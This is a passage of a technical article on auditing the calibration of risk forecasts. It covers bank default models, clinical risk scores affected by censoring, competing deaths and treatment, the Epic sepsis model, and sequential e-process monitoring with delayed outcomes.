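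The method can be too cautious once a few defaults occur. If two borrowers in grade B and one in grade C default, the overall rate is 0.375%, but the 95% limits for the three grades, assuming independent defaults, are 0.97%, 1.10% and 1.57%, all well above that rate. Pluto and Tasche suggest scaling the estimates down until their average matches an upper limit for the whole portfolio, which gives 0.74%, 0.84% and 1.22%.

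The Bayesian alternative produces an average PD as well as a limit. With no defaults, the average depends on the prior even more than the limit does. The next table uses the same 800 borrowers, treated as one group with independent defaults.

| Prior | Average PD after no defaults | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.06% | 0.24% |
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 0.12% | 0.37% |
| Earlier experience, Beta(2, 398) | 0.17% | 0.40% |

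The last prior has an average of 0.5% and carries about as much weight as 400 earlier borrowers, two of whom defaulted. The highest of the three averages is nearly three times the lowest. A prior based on experience with similar borrowers is the easiest to justify, but only if the bank can show where it came from. The bank can also replace the independent likelihood with the one-factor model, which would widen all three distributions.

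A bank with this little data can use standard risk weights, set by regulators, instead of its own estimate. The ECB encourages this for portfolios that are small or have little representative data.

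## Auditing clinical risk scores when care changes the outcome

An auditor of a clinical risk score has to deal with missing outcomes and with outcomes that the advice has changed. A clinic that gives patients a ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke has to wait ten years for the outcomes, about ten times as long as a bank waits to learn which borrowers defaulted, and in the meantime it prescribes drugs to lower that risk.

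### A ten-year forecast after three years

Suppose an advisor gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of heart attack or stroke within ten years, and an auditor checks their records after three years. If the forecasts are right and the risk is even over time, about 30 patients will have had a heart attack or stroke. The other 970 are censored, because nobody knows yet whether they will have one in the remaining seven years.

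Dividing the 30 events by the 100 expected gives a misleading ratio of 0.3, as with the bank's early defaults. Keeping only the patients whose ten-year outcome is known is even worse, because it leaves just the 30 who had an event. The advisor expected 3 events among them, so the ratio is 10. *How to evaluate the calibration of a disease risk prediction tool* (Viallon, Bénichou and colleagues, 2007) uses this extreme case to show why auditors should not drop unfinished cases, although doing so was one of the most widely used methods.

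The bias remains after ten years if patients move away. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients have an event in the first five years. Of the other 950, 380 then leave the area, and 30 of the 570 who stay have an event in the next five years.

| Method | Calculation | Ten-year risk | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the patients who left | 80 / 620 | 12.9% | 1.29 |
| Count them as free of events | 80 / 1,000 | 8.0% | 0.80 |
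| Survival curve | 1 − (950/1,000) × (540/570) | 10.0% | 1.00 |
| Weighting | (50 + 30/0.6) / 1,000 | 10.0% | 1.00 |

Dropping the patients who left overstates the risk because it removes those who left healthy in year five but keeps those who had an event in year two. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the survival curve avoids this by using each patient for as long as the clinic can observe them. It multiplies the chance of getting through the first five years without an event by the chance of getting through the next five. Weighting gives the same answer. Of the 950 patients who were well at five years, 60% stayed, so each patient who stayed counts as 1/0.6, or 1.67, patients.

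Both methods assume that the people who left had the same risk as those who stayed. If the sickest patients moved to care homes elsewhere, both estimates would be too low. The auditor can relax the assumption by separately calculating the chance of staying for patients of different ages and states of health.

To check calibration across the range of forecasts, the auditor sorts patients into groups by stated risk and draws a survival curve for each group. A smooth calibration curve needs a value for every patient, including those who left. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) describes the usual substitute, the pseudo-observation, which measures how much one patient changes the estimate for the whole group:

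pseudo-observation = n × (estimate from all n patients) − (n − 1) × (estimate without this patient)

Another common shortcut adds up each patient's risk only until the patient has an event or leaves. This undercounts the expected events, because someone who has a heart attack in year one contributes one year of risk instead of ten. In an example from Viallon and colleagues, 10,000 people have a five-year risk of 5%, and the shortcut gives 490 expected events instead of 500. The error is smaller when the risk is lower, so it would hardly matter for the bank's borrowers, whose risk is 1%.

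The quickest remedy is to test a shorter horizon first, as the bank could with a three-month default probability. If the advisor also gives a three-year risk, the auditor can compare it with three years of outcomes. That comparison cannot show whether the forecast is right for years four to ten.

### Patients who die of something else first

The Kaplan–Meier method overstates how often an event such as kidney failure happens when many patients die before having it. The method treats patients who die as lost to follow-up, like patients who move away and may still develop kidney failure. It assumes that both groups have the same later risk as the patients who remain, even though those who died can no longer develop the condition.

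In *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation*, Ramspek, Teece and colleagues (2021) tested the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which international guidelines recommend, on 13,489 Swedish patients with advanced kidney disease. Within five years, 20% had developed kidney failure and 25% had died without it. The five-year forecasts looked excellent when checked with the Kaplan–Meier method, but the same method gave probabilities of kidney failure, death and neither that added up to 120%.

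The remedy is the cumulative incidence function, which treats people who have died as no longer able to have the event. With it, the observed-to-expected ratio was 0.94 at two years but 0.76 at five. In the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, the equation predicted kidney failure for 81%, but 58% developed it. The equation came close to the risk patients would face if nobody died before kidney failure, but patients deciding whether to prepare for dialysis need a risk that accounts for the chance of dying first.

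To allow for deaths from other causes in its forecasts, an advisor needs suitable death rates. Brentnall and Cuzick (2019), in *Risk models for breast cancer and their validation*, explain that breast cancer models often take these rates from national statistics by age. This is reasonable for breast cancer but less so for lung cancer, because smoking also causes many of the deaths from other causes. Few papers address calibration when people can die of other causes, according to *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation*. In lending, the equivalent is early repayment, since a borrower who has repaid can no longer default.

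### When treatment reverses the verdict

Now suppose that all ten years are complete and no patient has left. The clinic gave every patient with a forecast of 10% or more a drug that halves the risk. The table shows two advisors, each of which forecast a 10% risk for each of 1,000 patients.

| | Stated risk | True risk without treatment | Events after treatment | Ratio the auditor finds | Ratio without treatment |
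|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advisor | 10% | 10% | 50 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Advisor that halves the risk | 10% | 20% | 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The auditor would fault the correct advisor for overprediction and pass the one that understates every risk by half. If the developer of the correct advisor then halves its forecasts to 5%, the next 1,000 patients fall below the treatment threshold, go without the drug and have 100 events instead of 50. The next audit then finds underprediction. The audit would miss the harm from the other advisor. Its patients are still at 10% after treatment, and some of them might have chosen a second drug if they had known that they started at 20%.

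Usually only some patients take the treatment. If a share u takes it, it removes a share e of the risk, and those who take it are otherwise like those who do not, then

ratio found = (true untreated risk / stated risk) × (1 − u × e)

Suppose an advisor correctly predicts each patient's risk without treatment, and 60% of patients then take a drug that halves that risk. The ratio of observed to predicted events will be 0.7, and more effective care would make the advisor look even worse calibrated.

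Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this effect in simulations where the model never changed. When the model's alerts raised the share of patients who received an intervention by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity (the share of events the model flagged) was off by about 40%. The measured share of flagged patients who had the event was off by about 65%.

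Patients below the alert threshold provide a useful check. Ansari and colleagues show that these patients' outcomes stay undistorted as long as the advisor affects care only through its alerts. Suppose the advisor that reports half the true risk also gave 1,000 other patients a risk of 4%, and the clinic left them untreated. The auditor would expect 40 events and find about 80, which would reveal the error. However, this check can miss errors in an advisor that is right about low-risk patients and wrong about high-risk ones.

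### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Treatment can prevent the illness a model forecasts, but a forecast of death can also come true because it led doctors to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only the patients with better prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the wrong patients.

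Invented survival rates for 500 patients of each kind show what an auditor would find:

| | Fast-growing tumours | Slow-growing tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast survival | 40% | 60% | |
| Survival before launch, with everyone treated | 40% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Survival after launch, with only slow-growing tumours treated | 20% | 60% | 0.71 |

Using the model leads to 100 more deaths, yet its AUROC improves. A calibration check would reveal a problem here, because 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive instead of the expected 200. But if the model had wrongly forecast 20% survival for these patients from the start, the hospital would have withheld treatment, 20% would have survived, and the model would have looked perfectly calibrated.

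The opposite mistake is to withdraw a model that works. If an advisor directs an effective new treatment to high-risk patients, fewer of them have the event. Their outcomes become harder to tell apart from those of low-risk patients, so the AUROC falls as a result of the advice helping.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration. If a model was calibrated on past patients and remains calibrated after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome. The proof covers a simple setting, in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Within that setting, stable calibration is a sign that a model meant to improve treatment is not doing so.

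That result applies to forecasts compared with the outcomes observed after launch. A forecast of a patient's risk without treatment can remain correct while treatment saves lives, but to check it, the auditor needs to know what would have happened to treated patients if they had not been treated.

### Applicants the bank turned away

Lenders have an extreme version of the same problem. Treatment changes a patient's outcome, but a rejected applicant has no loan to default on, so there is no outcome to record. Suppose a bank's advisor gives 200 applicants a 10% risk of default and the bank rejects them all. If their true risk was 3%, the bank can't discover the error by counting defaults.

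Rejections can also distort the results for approved borrowers. Suppose the advisor gives 1,100 applicants a 1% risk, and 11 would default if all were approved. Loan officers meet the applicants and, using information the advisor doesn't have, reject 100 who seem unreliable. Those 100 have a true risk of 4%, so the other 1,000 have 7 defaults, while the advisor predicted 10. The auditor finds a ratio of observed to predicted defaults of 0.7, even though the advisor was calibrated for the full group it assessed.

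Some rejected applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may know how those loans ended. This evidence is imperfect because the other lender's terms may be harsher and the applicants it accepted may be the safer ones. The bank can test the advisor directly by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject. If it lends to 50 of the 200 and the advisor's 10% is right, it should expect 5 defaults and, at €5,000 each, a loss of €25,000. One default or none would be evidence that 10% is too high. That result would occur 3% of the time if the true risk were 10%, and 56% of the time if it were 3%.

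### Four ways to recover the missing outcome

Each remedy replaces the outcome that nobody saw with an assumption, an experiment or a delay.

| Approach | What has to be true | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the risk under a stated treatment, and test it on patients who followed that treatment | The record contains everything that influenced both the treatment choice and the outcome | Detailed treatment records and fewer usable events |
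| Correct the results for the treatment given | The auditor knows how well the treatment works in these patients | Any error about the treatment becomes an error in the audit |
| Withhold the advice from a random fraction | Doctors treat those patients as they would without an advisor | Some patients may miss care that would have helped |
| Run the advisor silently before launch | Patients and ordinary care stay the same after launch | A delay of at least one outcome window |

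**Risk under a stated treatment.** "Your risk is 10%" may mean the risk with no drug, with a drug, or with whatever care patients usually get. An advisor can avoid this ambiguity by stating which treatment the estimate assumes, for example "10% if you take no statin" (a drug that lowers cholesterol).

The auditor tests a forecast of untreated risk by following each patient only until they start a statin, then giving more weight to similar patients who never did. Suppose the advisor gives 500 smokers and 500 non-smokers a 10% risk without treatment, when the true risks are 15% for smokers and 5% for non-smokers. At the start, doctors treat 400 of the smokers and 100 of the non-smokers. The untreated patients are then 100 smokers with 15 events and 400 non-smokers with 20 events, a rate of 7%. To correct for who was treated, the auditor counts each untreated smoker as five smokers and each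 untreated non-smoker as 1.25 non-smokers. The weighted count is 75 + 25 = 100 events among 1,000 patients, or 10%, so the forecast was right on average. If doctors had treated every smoker, the auditor couldn't have made this correction, because there would have been no untreated smokers to count.

These forecasts are also difficult to build because patients return for new ones. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient whose systolic blood pressure falls from 140 to 130 after they start a drug. A model that lowers the predicted risk by the drug's known benefit, and then lowers it again for the reduced pressure, counts the same benefit twice. One solution is to keep entering the pre-treatment pressure.

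Sperrin and colleagues applied their models to 4 million people in the UK. A version that could handle many treatments had an average calibration error of 0.005, and combining it with an ordinary predictive model reduced the error to 0.001. These results are encouraging, but good calibration under the care people received does not prove that forecasts of outcomes under different care are right.

**Correcting for treatment.** Adding treatment to the model as another predictor often fails to correct for its effect, because doctors treat the patients they are most worried about. Sperrin and colleagues note that blood pressure drugs commonly appear to raise risk in a predictive model, although the drugs lower it.

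Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many events the advisor's alerts prevented and add them back. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and its advisor flags 1,000 of them, with an average forecast of 10%. Only 60 of the flagged patients have the event, for a ratio of 0.6. Since launch, the number of patients who receive treatment has risen from 500 to 1,000, and treatment lowers a patient's risk by 8 percentage points. The 500 additional treatments therefore prevented about 40 events:

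corrected rate = (60 + 40) / 1,000 = 10%

The corrected ratio is 1. If treatment lowered the risk by only 4 points, the corrected rate would be 8% and the ratio 0.8, so the audit depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. In simulations, Ansari and colleagues' corrected measures closely matched the true values. The method is limited to yes-or-no outcomes, one prediction per patient and advice that reaches doctors only as alerts.

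A clinic can audit the advisor by withholding its forecast for a random 100 of the 1,000 patients it scores at 10% risk. If doctors prescribe no drug to these 100 and the advisor is correct, about 10 should have a heart attack or stroke. An alarm set to go off at 16 or more would do so 4% of the time if the advisor is correct and 87% of the time if the true risk is 20%. When the advisor is correct, withholding leads to about five additional heart attacks or strokes, because the drug would have prevented half of the ten. If doctors treat some of the 100 anyway, the test measures risk under ordinary care rather than untreated risk.

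Doctors who see forecasts for some patients may also start to treat the others differently. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising caregivers instead of patients, so that only some caregivers have the model. Comparing the two groups shows whether the advice improves outcomes, which no calibration test can show, and the group without the model also provides outcomes that the advice did not affect. But patients of the same caregiver tend to resemble each other, so such a trial needs more patients than one that randomises them individually.

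The ethical objection is that withholding the advice may harm patients. Ansari and colleagues point out that once doctors rely on a tool and it becomes part of standard care, patients without its output may be at risk or receive less than their fair share of attention. The objection is weaker before anyone has shown that the advice helps. In the radiotherapy example, patients would have been better off without it. The objection is also weaker when a hospital group cannot install the advisor everywhere at once, because choosing the order at random does not increase the average delay.

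Another reply is to withhold advice only when the forecast is close to the decision threshold. The bank's threshold for manual review is 2%. For loans with forecasts between 1.5% and 2.5%, the wrong choice costs at most €25 per loan if the forecasts are right. The bank could therefore choose at random which of these loans to review, and learn about calibration in the range where errors affect its decisions.

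None of these replies justifies withholding an advisor that prompts urgent treatment and is known to save lives. For such an advisor, the auditor has to rely on the corrections, which require stronger assumptions. The same problem arises when hospitals depend on a tool, even without good evidence that it helps. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, would ideally have run two versions of a sepsis model silently side by side, but could not because the hospitals depended on the models for care.

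Before launch, the hospital can run the advisor silently, logging its forecasts without showing them to anyone. The forecasts then can't change the outcomes, and patients keep the care they already had. For sepsis, which develops within hours or days, a few months may produce enough events. For a ten-year heart risk, a silent test can realistically cover only a shorter horizon. The results also go out of date as patients and treatments change. The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* notes that most articles in its collection stopped short of silent testing and prospective trials, and describes this as part of a wider gap in research.

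### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 7% involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and was poorly calibrated. Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

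Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise. Results from later tests of the same model varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

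Those results describe the old version of the model. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still used the old version. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, while the old version ran silently in the background.

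| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better at ranking patients, but it still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a hospital cannot assume that a score means the same thing there as elsewhere. The main results concern discrimination, and the calibration plots are in a supplement.

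The study also illustrates how advice can change recorded outcomes without changing anyone's health. Its definition of sepsis requires signs of organ failure plus a suspected infection, and an infection counts as suspected only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert can prompt doctors to do both. Suppose 15 of 100 flagged patients would have met the definition without an alert, and alerts lead doctors to test and treat 10 more whose organs are failing for another reason. The count rises to 25, and the model looks more accurate than it is.

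Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the results. They are somewhat reassured because sepsis rates stayed close to past levels and the new alerts replaced old ones within the same routine. This makes a large distortion less likely. But the past rates also came from hospitals with sepsis alerts, and extra diagnoses could have offset the cases that early treatment prevented. The comparison may also favour the new version, because both versions were scored on outcomes that only the new version's alerts could influence.

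*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a similar gap for other Epic models, whose AUROCs were lower and more variable in real-world studies than in Epic's own reports.

### Falling heart risk in England

Calibration can also drift because the population's risk changes, whatever doctors do with the forecasts. QRISK2, the British heart risk score, understated ten-year risk by 3.2% for patients in 1998–2001 and overstated it by 2.2% for those in 2006–2010, according to *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2*.

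Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020), in *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, investigated why such scores come to overpredict. Using the records of 3.9 million patients in England, they built a model in the style of QRISK3, the next version of the score, but predicted risk over five years instead of ten. They developed the model on patients who entered the data before 2010 and tested it on those who entered later. It was well calibrated for the earlier patients but substantially overpredicted risk for the later ones.

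Adding the date of entry to the model removed most of the error. It lowered the average five-year forecast for the later patients by about a third, from 1.28% to 0.83% for women and from 1.91% to 1.27% for men.

An auditor has to know whether treatment caused such a fall. If statins had caused it, lowering the forecasts would take statins away from the people they were protecting. Pate and colleagues therefore estimated what the trend would have been if nobody had started a statin, using weights like those in the smoking example, updated every six months. The fall was still 33% for both women and men.

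A simpler calculation supports this conclusion. In the study's estimates, starting a statin lowered the rate of heart attacks and strokes by 19% to 29%. Even if every patient had started one on the first day, risk would have fallen by less than a third. Only 1% to 2% of patients started one each year, enough to lower the overall rate by roughly 1%.

Pate and colleagues did not establish what caused the fall. Blood pressure drugs or changes in how clinics record illness may have contributed. If the drugs were responsible, the argument against lowering the forecasts would apply again. Pate and colleagues want other researchers to reproduce the result before anyone changes the scores clinics use.

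An updated risk score can look better calibrated on one measure and worse on another. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, 2024) introduced QR4, which accounts for deaths from other causes. In calibration plots for 3.2 million people in England, the older score, QRISK3, overpredicted at high risks, while QR4's predictions were close to the observed risks. But the calibration slopes favour QRISK3. For women, its slope was 1.00, the ideal value, compared with 0.87 for QR4.

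A single year of data can also misrepresent the trend. In the same study, the rate of heart attacks and strokes was 4.03 per 1,000 person-years in 2020, the first year of the covid-19 pandemic, and 4.31 in 2021. An audit that covered only 2020 could have led a clinic to lower its forecasts just before the rate went back up. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes checking forecasts continually as outcomes arrive, because a single validation shows performance at only one time.

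## Watching a deployed advisor continuously

Outcomes arrive continuously, and few banks wait for the end of a planned audit to look at them. If a bank makes 1,000 loans a year, about 83 reach the 12-month mark each month, and each time someone will want to know whether the advisor still works.

### Why monthly tests raise so many false alarms

Suppose the advisor gives every borrower a 1% chance of default and is calibrated. Three or more of each month's 83 loans will then default in 5.1% of months, so an auditor who treats three or more defaults as an alarm is running roughly a 5% test each month. The chance of at least one false alarm is 47% in a year (1 − 0.949¹²) and 85% in three years.

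In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) simulated 36 months of mortgage monitoring and computed an ordinary 95% interval for the calibration slope each month. The true slope never changed, yet at least one of the 36 intervals missed it in 82% to 86% of runs.

Retesting the whole record each month raises the false-alarm rate less, because successive tests share most of their data. For a two-sided 5% test on roughly normal data, the chance of a false alarm is about 19% after 10 equally spaced tests and 25% after 20. If testing continues indefinitely, it approaches 100%. Bayesian monitoring is not automatically safer. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) points out that an alarm set at a 95% posterior probability does not by itself limit false alarms if the analyst can stop at any time.

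An auditor who knows there will be exactly 36 looks can solve the problem by setting a stricter limit at each one. In Xu's simulations, dividing the 5% by 36 brought the share of runs without a miss back to between 94% and 96%. But a bank rarely knows how long it will keep an advisor, or when a bad month will prompt an extra check.

### A bet against the advisor

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that an auditor may read at any time. It works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the true risk is q instead of the stated p. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give the payoffs for a yes-or-no event:

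after an event, multiply the stake by q / p

after a non-event, multiply it by (1 − q) / (1 − p)

For a stated 1% tested against 2%, each default doubles the stake and each repaid loan multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. If the advisor is right, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1

so the auditor can expect neither to gain nor to lose. This limits false alarms. Suppose the auditor stops on reaching 20. The average stake at that point is still at most 1, so the auditor cannot reach 20 more than one time in 20. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states the general result: if the advisor is calibrated, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor looks.

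If the true rate is 2%, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.0039 per case

Reaching 20 takes a total growth of ln 20, or 3.0, so the auditor needs roughly 765 cases, including about 15 defaults. The number needed depends heavily on luck, and five defaults are enough if they all come within the first 51 cases.

| Defaults among 1,000 cases | Evidence for 2% over 1% |
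|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 |
| 13 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 3.0 |
| 18 | 12 |
| 19 | 25 |
| 20 | 50 |

The table shows that being able to look at any time reduces statistical power. A single test at the end of the 1,000 cases raises an alarm at 16 defaults, where the e-process has reached only 3. If the true rate is 2%, the single test has an 85% chance of detecting it, and the e-process has about a 72% chance of reaching 20 by then. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* makes the same comparison for medical trials, where limits designed for a particular schedule of looks can be more powerful if that schedule is known in advance. The e-process is better when the schedule is open, because an auditor whose e-process has reached only 12 after 1,000 cases can continue.

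The bank can also bet in the other direction, to show that the advisor is good enough. Its decision rule depends on whether the default rate is below 2%, so the auditor tries to refute the claim that the rate is 2% or more. The auditor bets on a rate of 1%, so each default halves the stake and each repaid loan raises it by about 1%. If the true rate is 1%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 960 loans.

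### Choosing what to bet on

The 5% guarantee holds for any q the auditor chooses before seeing the outcome, but the chance of detecting an error depends heavily on that choice. The next table assumes a stated risk of 1% and a true rate of 2%.

| Rate the auditor bets on | Typical number of cases to reach 20 |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 950 |
| 2% | 765 |
| 3% | 1,520 |
| 4% | never: the stake halves about every 285 cases |
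| 5% | never: the stake halves about every 84 cases |

Henzi and colleagues show that the average multiplier exceeds 1 whenever q lies on the same side of p as the true rate. With q at 4%, the average multiplier is 1.03 per case, but the whole gain comes from a few runs with many early defaults, and in a typical run the auditor loses nearly everything. The auditor also loses by betting on the wrong side of p, so an auditor who bets on 2% will never find out if the advisor overstates risk.

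The usual protection is a mixture of bets. The auditor splits the initial stake equally among four rates, such as 0.5%, 1.5%, 2% and 4%, lets each part grow or shrink on its own, and adds them up. The total is always at least a quarter of what the best bet alone would have produced. If the true rate is 2%, the auditor may therefore have to wait until a bet on 2% alone would have reached 80 instead of 20, which takes about 1,120 loans at worst. In return, the audit can also detect overstatement. Small errors are still hard to find with any mixture. If the true rate is 1.5%, even a bet on exactly 1.5% needs about 2,740 loans.

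With a longer record, the auditor can estimate q from earlier outcomes. Henzi and colleagues do this for forecasts that vary from case to case. In their safe version of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, they fit a monotone regression to half of the data, bet on the fitted curve with the other half, and average the results over many random splits. The auditor then doesn't have to choose bins, a choice that can determine the result of the ordinary test. On forecasts of credit card defaults in Taiwan in 2005, the ordinary test's p-value for a single set of forecasts ranged from 0 to 0.91 across 80 reasonable ways of forming the bins. The safe test gave clear evidence against the uncorrected model.

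In simulations with a calibrated model, the safe test rejected the model in at most 1% of runs, compared with about 5% for the ordinary test, but it also detected fewer real errors. Versions that used the true probabilities as their bets did about as well as the ordinary test, so the main difficulty is estimating a good bet. With only ten defaults, an auditor would have about five to estimate it from, so a mixture fixed in advance is the better choice. The split version is also designed for one fixed data set, so to monitor an advisor, the auditor has to take the cases in time order and base each bet only on earlier ones.

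The auditor must also choose which cases to bet on. Suppose half the loans are farm loans, of which 2% default, and the rest are shop loans, which never default, while the advisor gives every loan a 1% risk. A bet that all loans have a 2% risk will lose money, because the overall rate is 1%. A bet on the farm loans alone will typically reach 20 after 765 of them. *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, predicted sales for the Rossmann chain of shops. Audits that ignored the type of day rarely rejected the model's forecasts of middling sales levels, but audits that took account of promotions and Saturdays did reject them. An audit that uses less information keeps its false-alarm guarantee but may have no power to detect miscalibration.

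An advisor can remain miscalibrated while the stake falls. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) tested 24-hour forecasts of wind gusts at Schwerin in Germany, basing each bet on past errors. The evidence against the forecasts passed 10 million at the end of 2011, then fell almost to zero because the forecasts' bias had changed direction and the bets were now on the wrong side. Over the whole period the two biases nearly cancelled, so a histogram of the errors looked fine. The 2011 alarm remains valid, so an auditor should record the highest value reached as well as the latest one.

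### When outcomes arrive late

Delay can cause a bookkeeping error if the auditor records defaults sooner than repayments. Suppose 1,000 loans start together in January and five default by June, which is on schedule for a 1% risk over 12 months. An auditor who enters each default immediately, but enters repaid loans only when their 12 months end, will have a stake of 2⁵ = 32 in June, with no repayments entered to reduce it. The auditor should instead enter all the loans in a batch together, when their 12 months end.

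If borrowers default independently, nothing more is needed, and the delay only postpones the evidence. But forecasts with overlapping windows often depend on the same news. In the extreme case, an advisor says every month for a year that a government has a 1% chance of default, and all 12 forecasts concern the same payment date. If the government defaults, the auditor's stake doubles 12 times, to 4,096. The average stake under a calibrated advisor is then

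0.01 × 4,096 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99)¹² = 41.8

instead of 1. The bets are no longer fair, because the auditor placed all of them before learning the result of any.

Arnold and colleagues solve this by separating forecasts that overlap. With 12-month windows and monthly forecasts, the auditor keeps 12 separate stakes, one for all the January forecasts, one for all the February forecasts and so on. Within each, one window closes before the next opens, so multiplying is legitimate. The auditor then averages the 12 stakes. That average is valid on a date fixed in advance, but Ville's inequality does not cover it, so an auditor who may stop at any time has to meet a stricter rule. The rule takes the highest value that each stake has reached so far, averages those, and raises the alarm level from 20 to

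20 × e × ln(h)

where h is the number of periods until the outcome is known and e is about 2.718.

| Months until the outcome is known | Alarm level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 60 |
| 6 | 97 |
| 12 | 135 |

Arnold and colleagues also describe an alternative that keeps the level at 20 but discounts the average by the worst result any outstanding bet could still produce. They warn that this can be very conservative, since some bets can lose almost everything on one outcome. The discount is mild for rare events. A bet on 83 loans does worst if none defaults, which leaves 43% of the stake, so the average has to reach about 46 instead of 20.

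Keeping the 12 stakes separate causes the larger delay. If each stake doubles, their average is only 2, whereas multiplying them together would give 4,096. If the true rate is 2%, a typical stake needs about 1,250 loans to reach 135 and 980 to reach 46. At 83 loans a year for each starting month, that takes about 15 years and 12 years respectively. A few stakes that grow unusually fast can raise the average some years sooner, but the bank will probably have replaced the advisor by then.

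*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of this method. It tests nine ways of forecasting inflation 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland by checking whether outcomes fell evenly across the forecast distributions. One model's one-month forecasts for the euro area passed an ordinary test on the full record, with a p-value of 0.82. The e-process stayed near 1 for most of the record, then began to climb sharply in late 2022 and reached about 10 million, because the forecasts had become too narrow during the surge in inflation. At longer horizons the ordinary test sometimes did better. It rejected one simple benchmark's longer-range forecasts for the United States with p-values of 0.001 to 0.005, while the e-process rose little. Another model failed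 in the 2008 financial crisis, but the e-process gave strong evidence against its six-month forecasts only in 2021.

Shortening the forecasts, where the advisor allows it, is a better way to deal with delay. If the advisor gives each surviving loan a probability of default in the coming month, every window closes before the next one opens and a single product is valid. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) lists similar counting-process methods among existing approaches to delayed outcomes in experiments. However, shortening the forecasts means testing the monthly probabilities, and the bank may be acting on the yearly one.

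Shorter windows do not solve the problem of correlated defaults. In the one-in-20 bad year described above, 31 of 1,000 borrowers default although their long-run risk is exactly 1%. A loan-by-loan bet that the risk is 2% would multiply the auditor's stake by about 115,000. The auditor can instead place one bet a year on the total number of defaults, assuming an asset correlation of 12% whether the long-run risk is 1% or 2%. The same 31 defaults then multiply the stake by less than 3.

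### "How many" and "which loans"

Xu's study handles shared shocks differently. It uses American mortgage data from Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from lenders, and the event it studies is prepayment, not default. Borrowers prepay when they refinance or sell, so a fall in interest rates can push the number of prepayments far above the forecast. The monitoring team then has to decide whether only the overall level of the forecast is wrong or its predictions no longer distinguish the borrowers who are likely to prepay.

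Xu tests the calibration slope separately from the overall level of risk (the calibration intercept) by taking the number of prepayments each month as given and examining only which loans prepaid. Suppose the model gives loan A four times the odds of loan B, and exactly one of them prepays. If the slope is 1, the probability that it was A is 80%. If the slope is 0.5, A's true odds are only twice B's, and the probability is 67%. A refinancing wave that triples the odds of both loans leaves these percentages unchanged, so the test does not depend on the intercept.

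The data cover 1.3 million loans made from 1999 to 2024. In each month Xu monitored 20,000 of them, about 300 of which would prepay at the average rate. One version of the model was retrained every January and another stayed frozen. Three monitors ran on the forecasts:

- A level monitor looked for an intercept more than 0.10 from zero, which means odds about 10% too high or too low.
- A slope test, an e-process started once and never reset, looked for a slope below 0.646.
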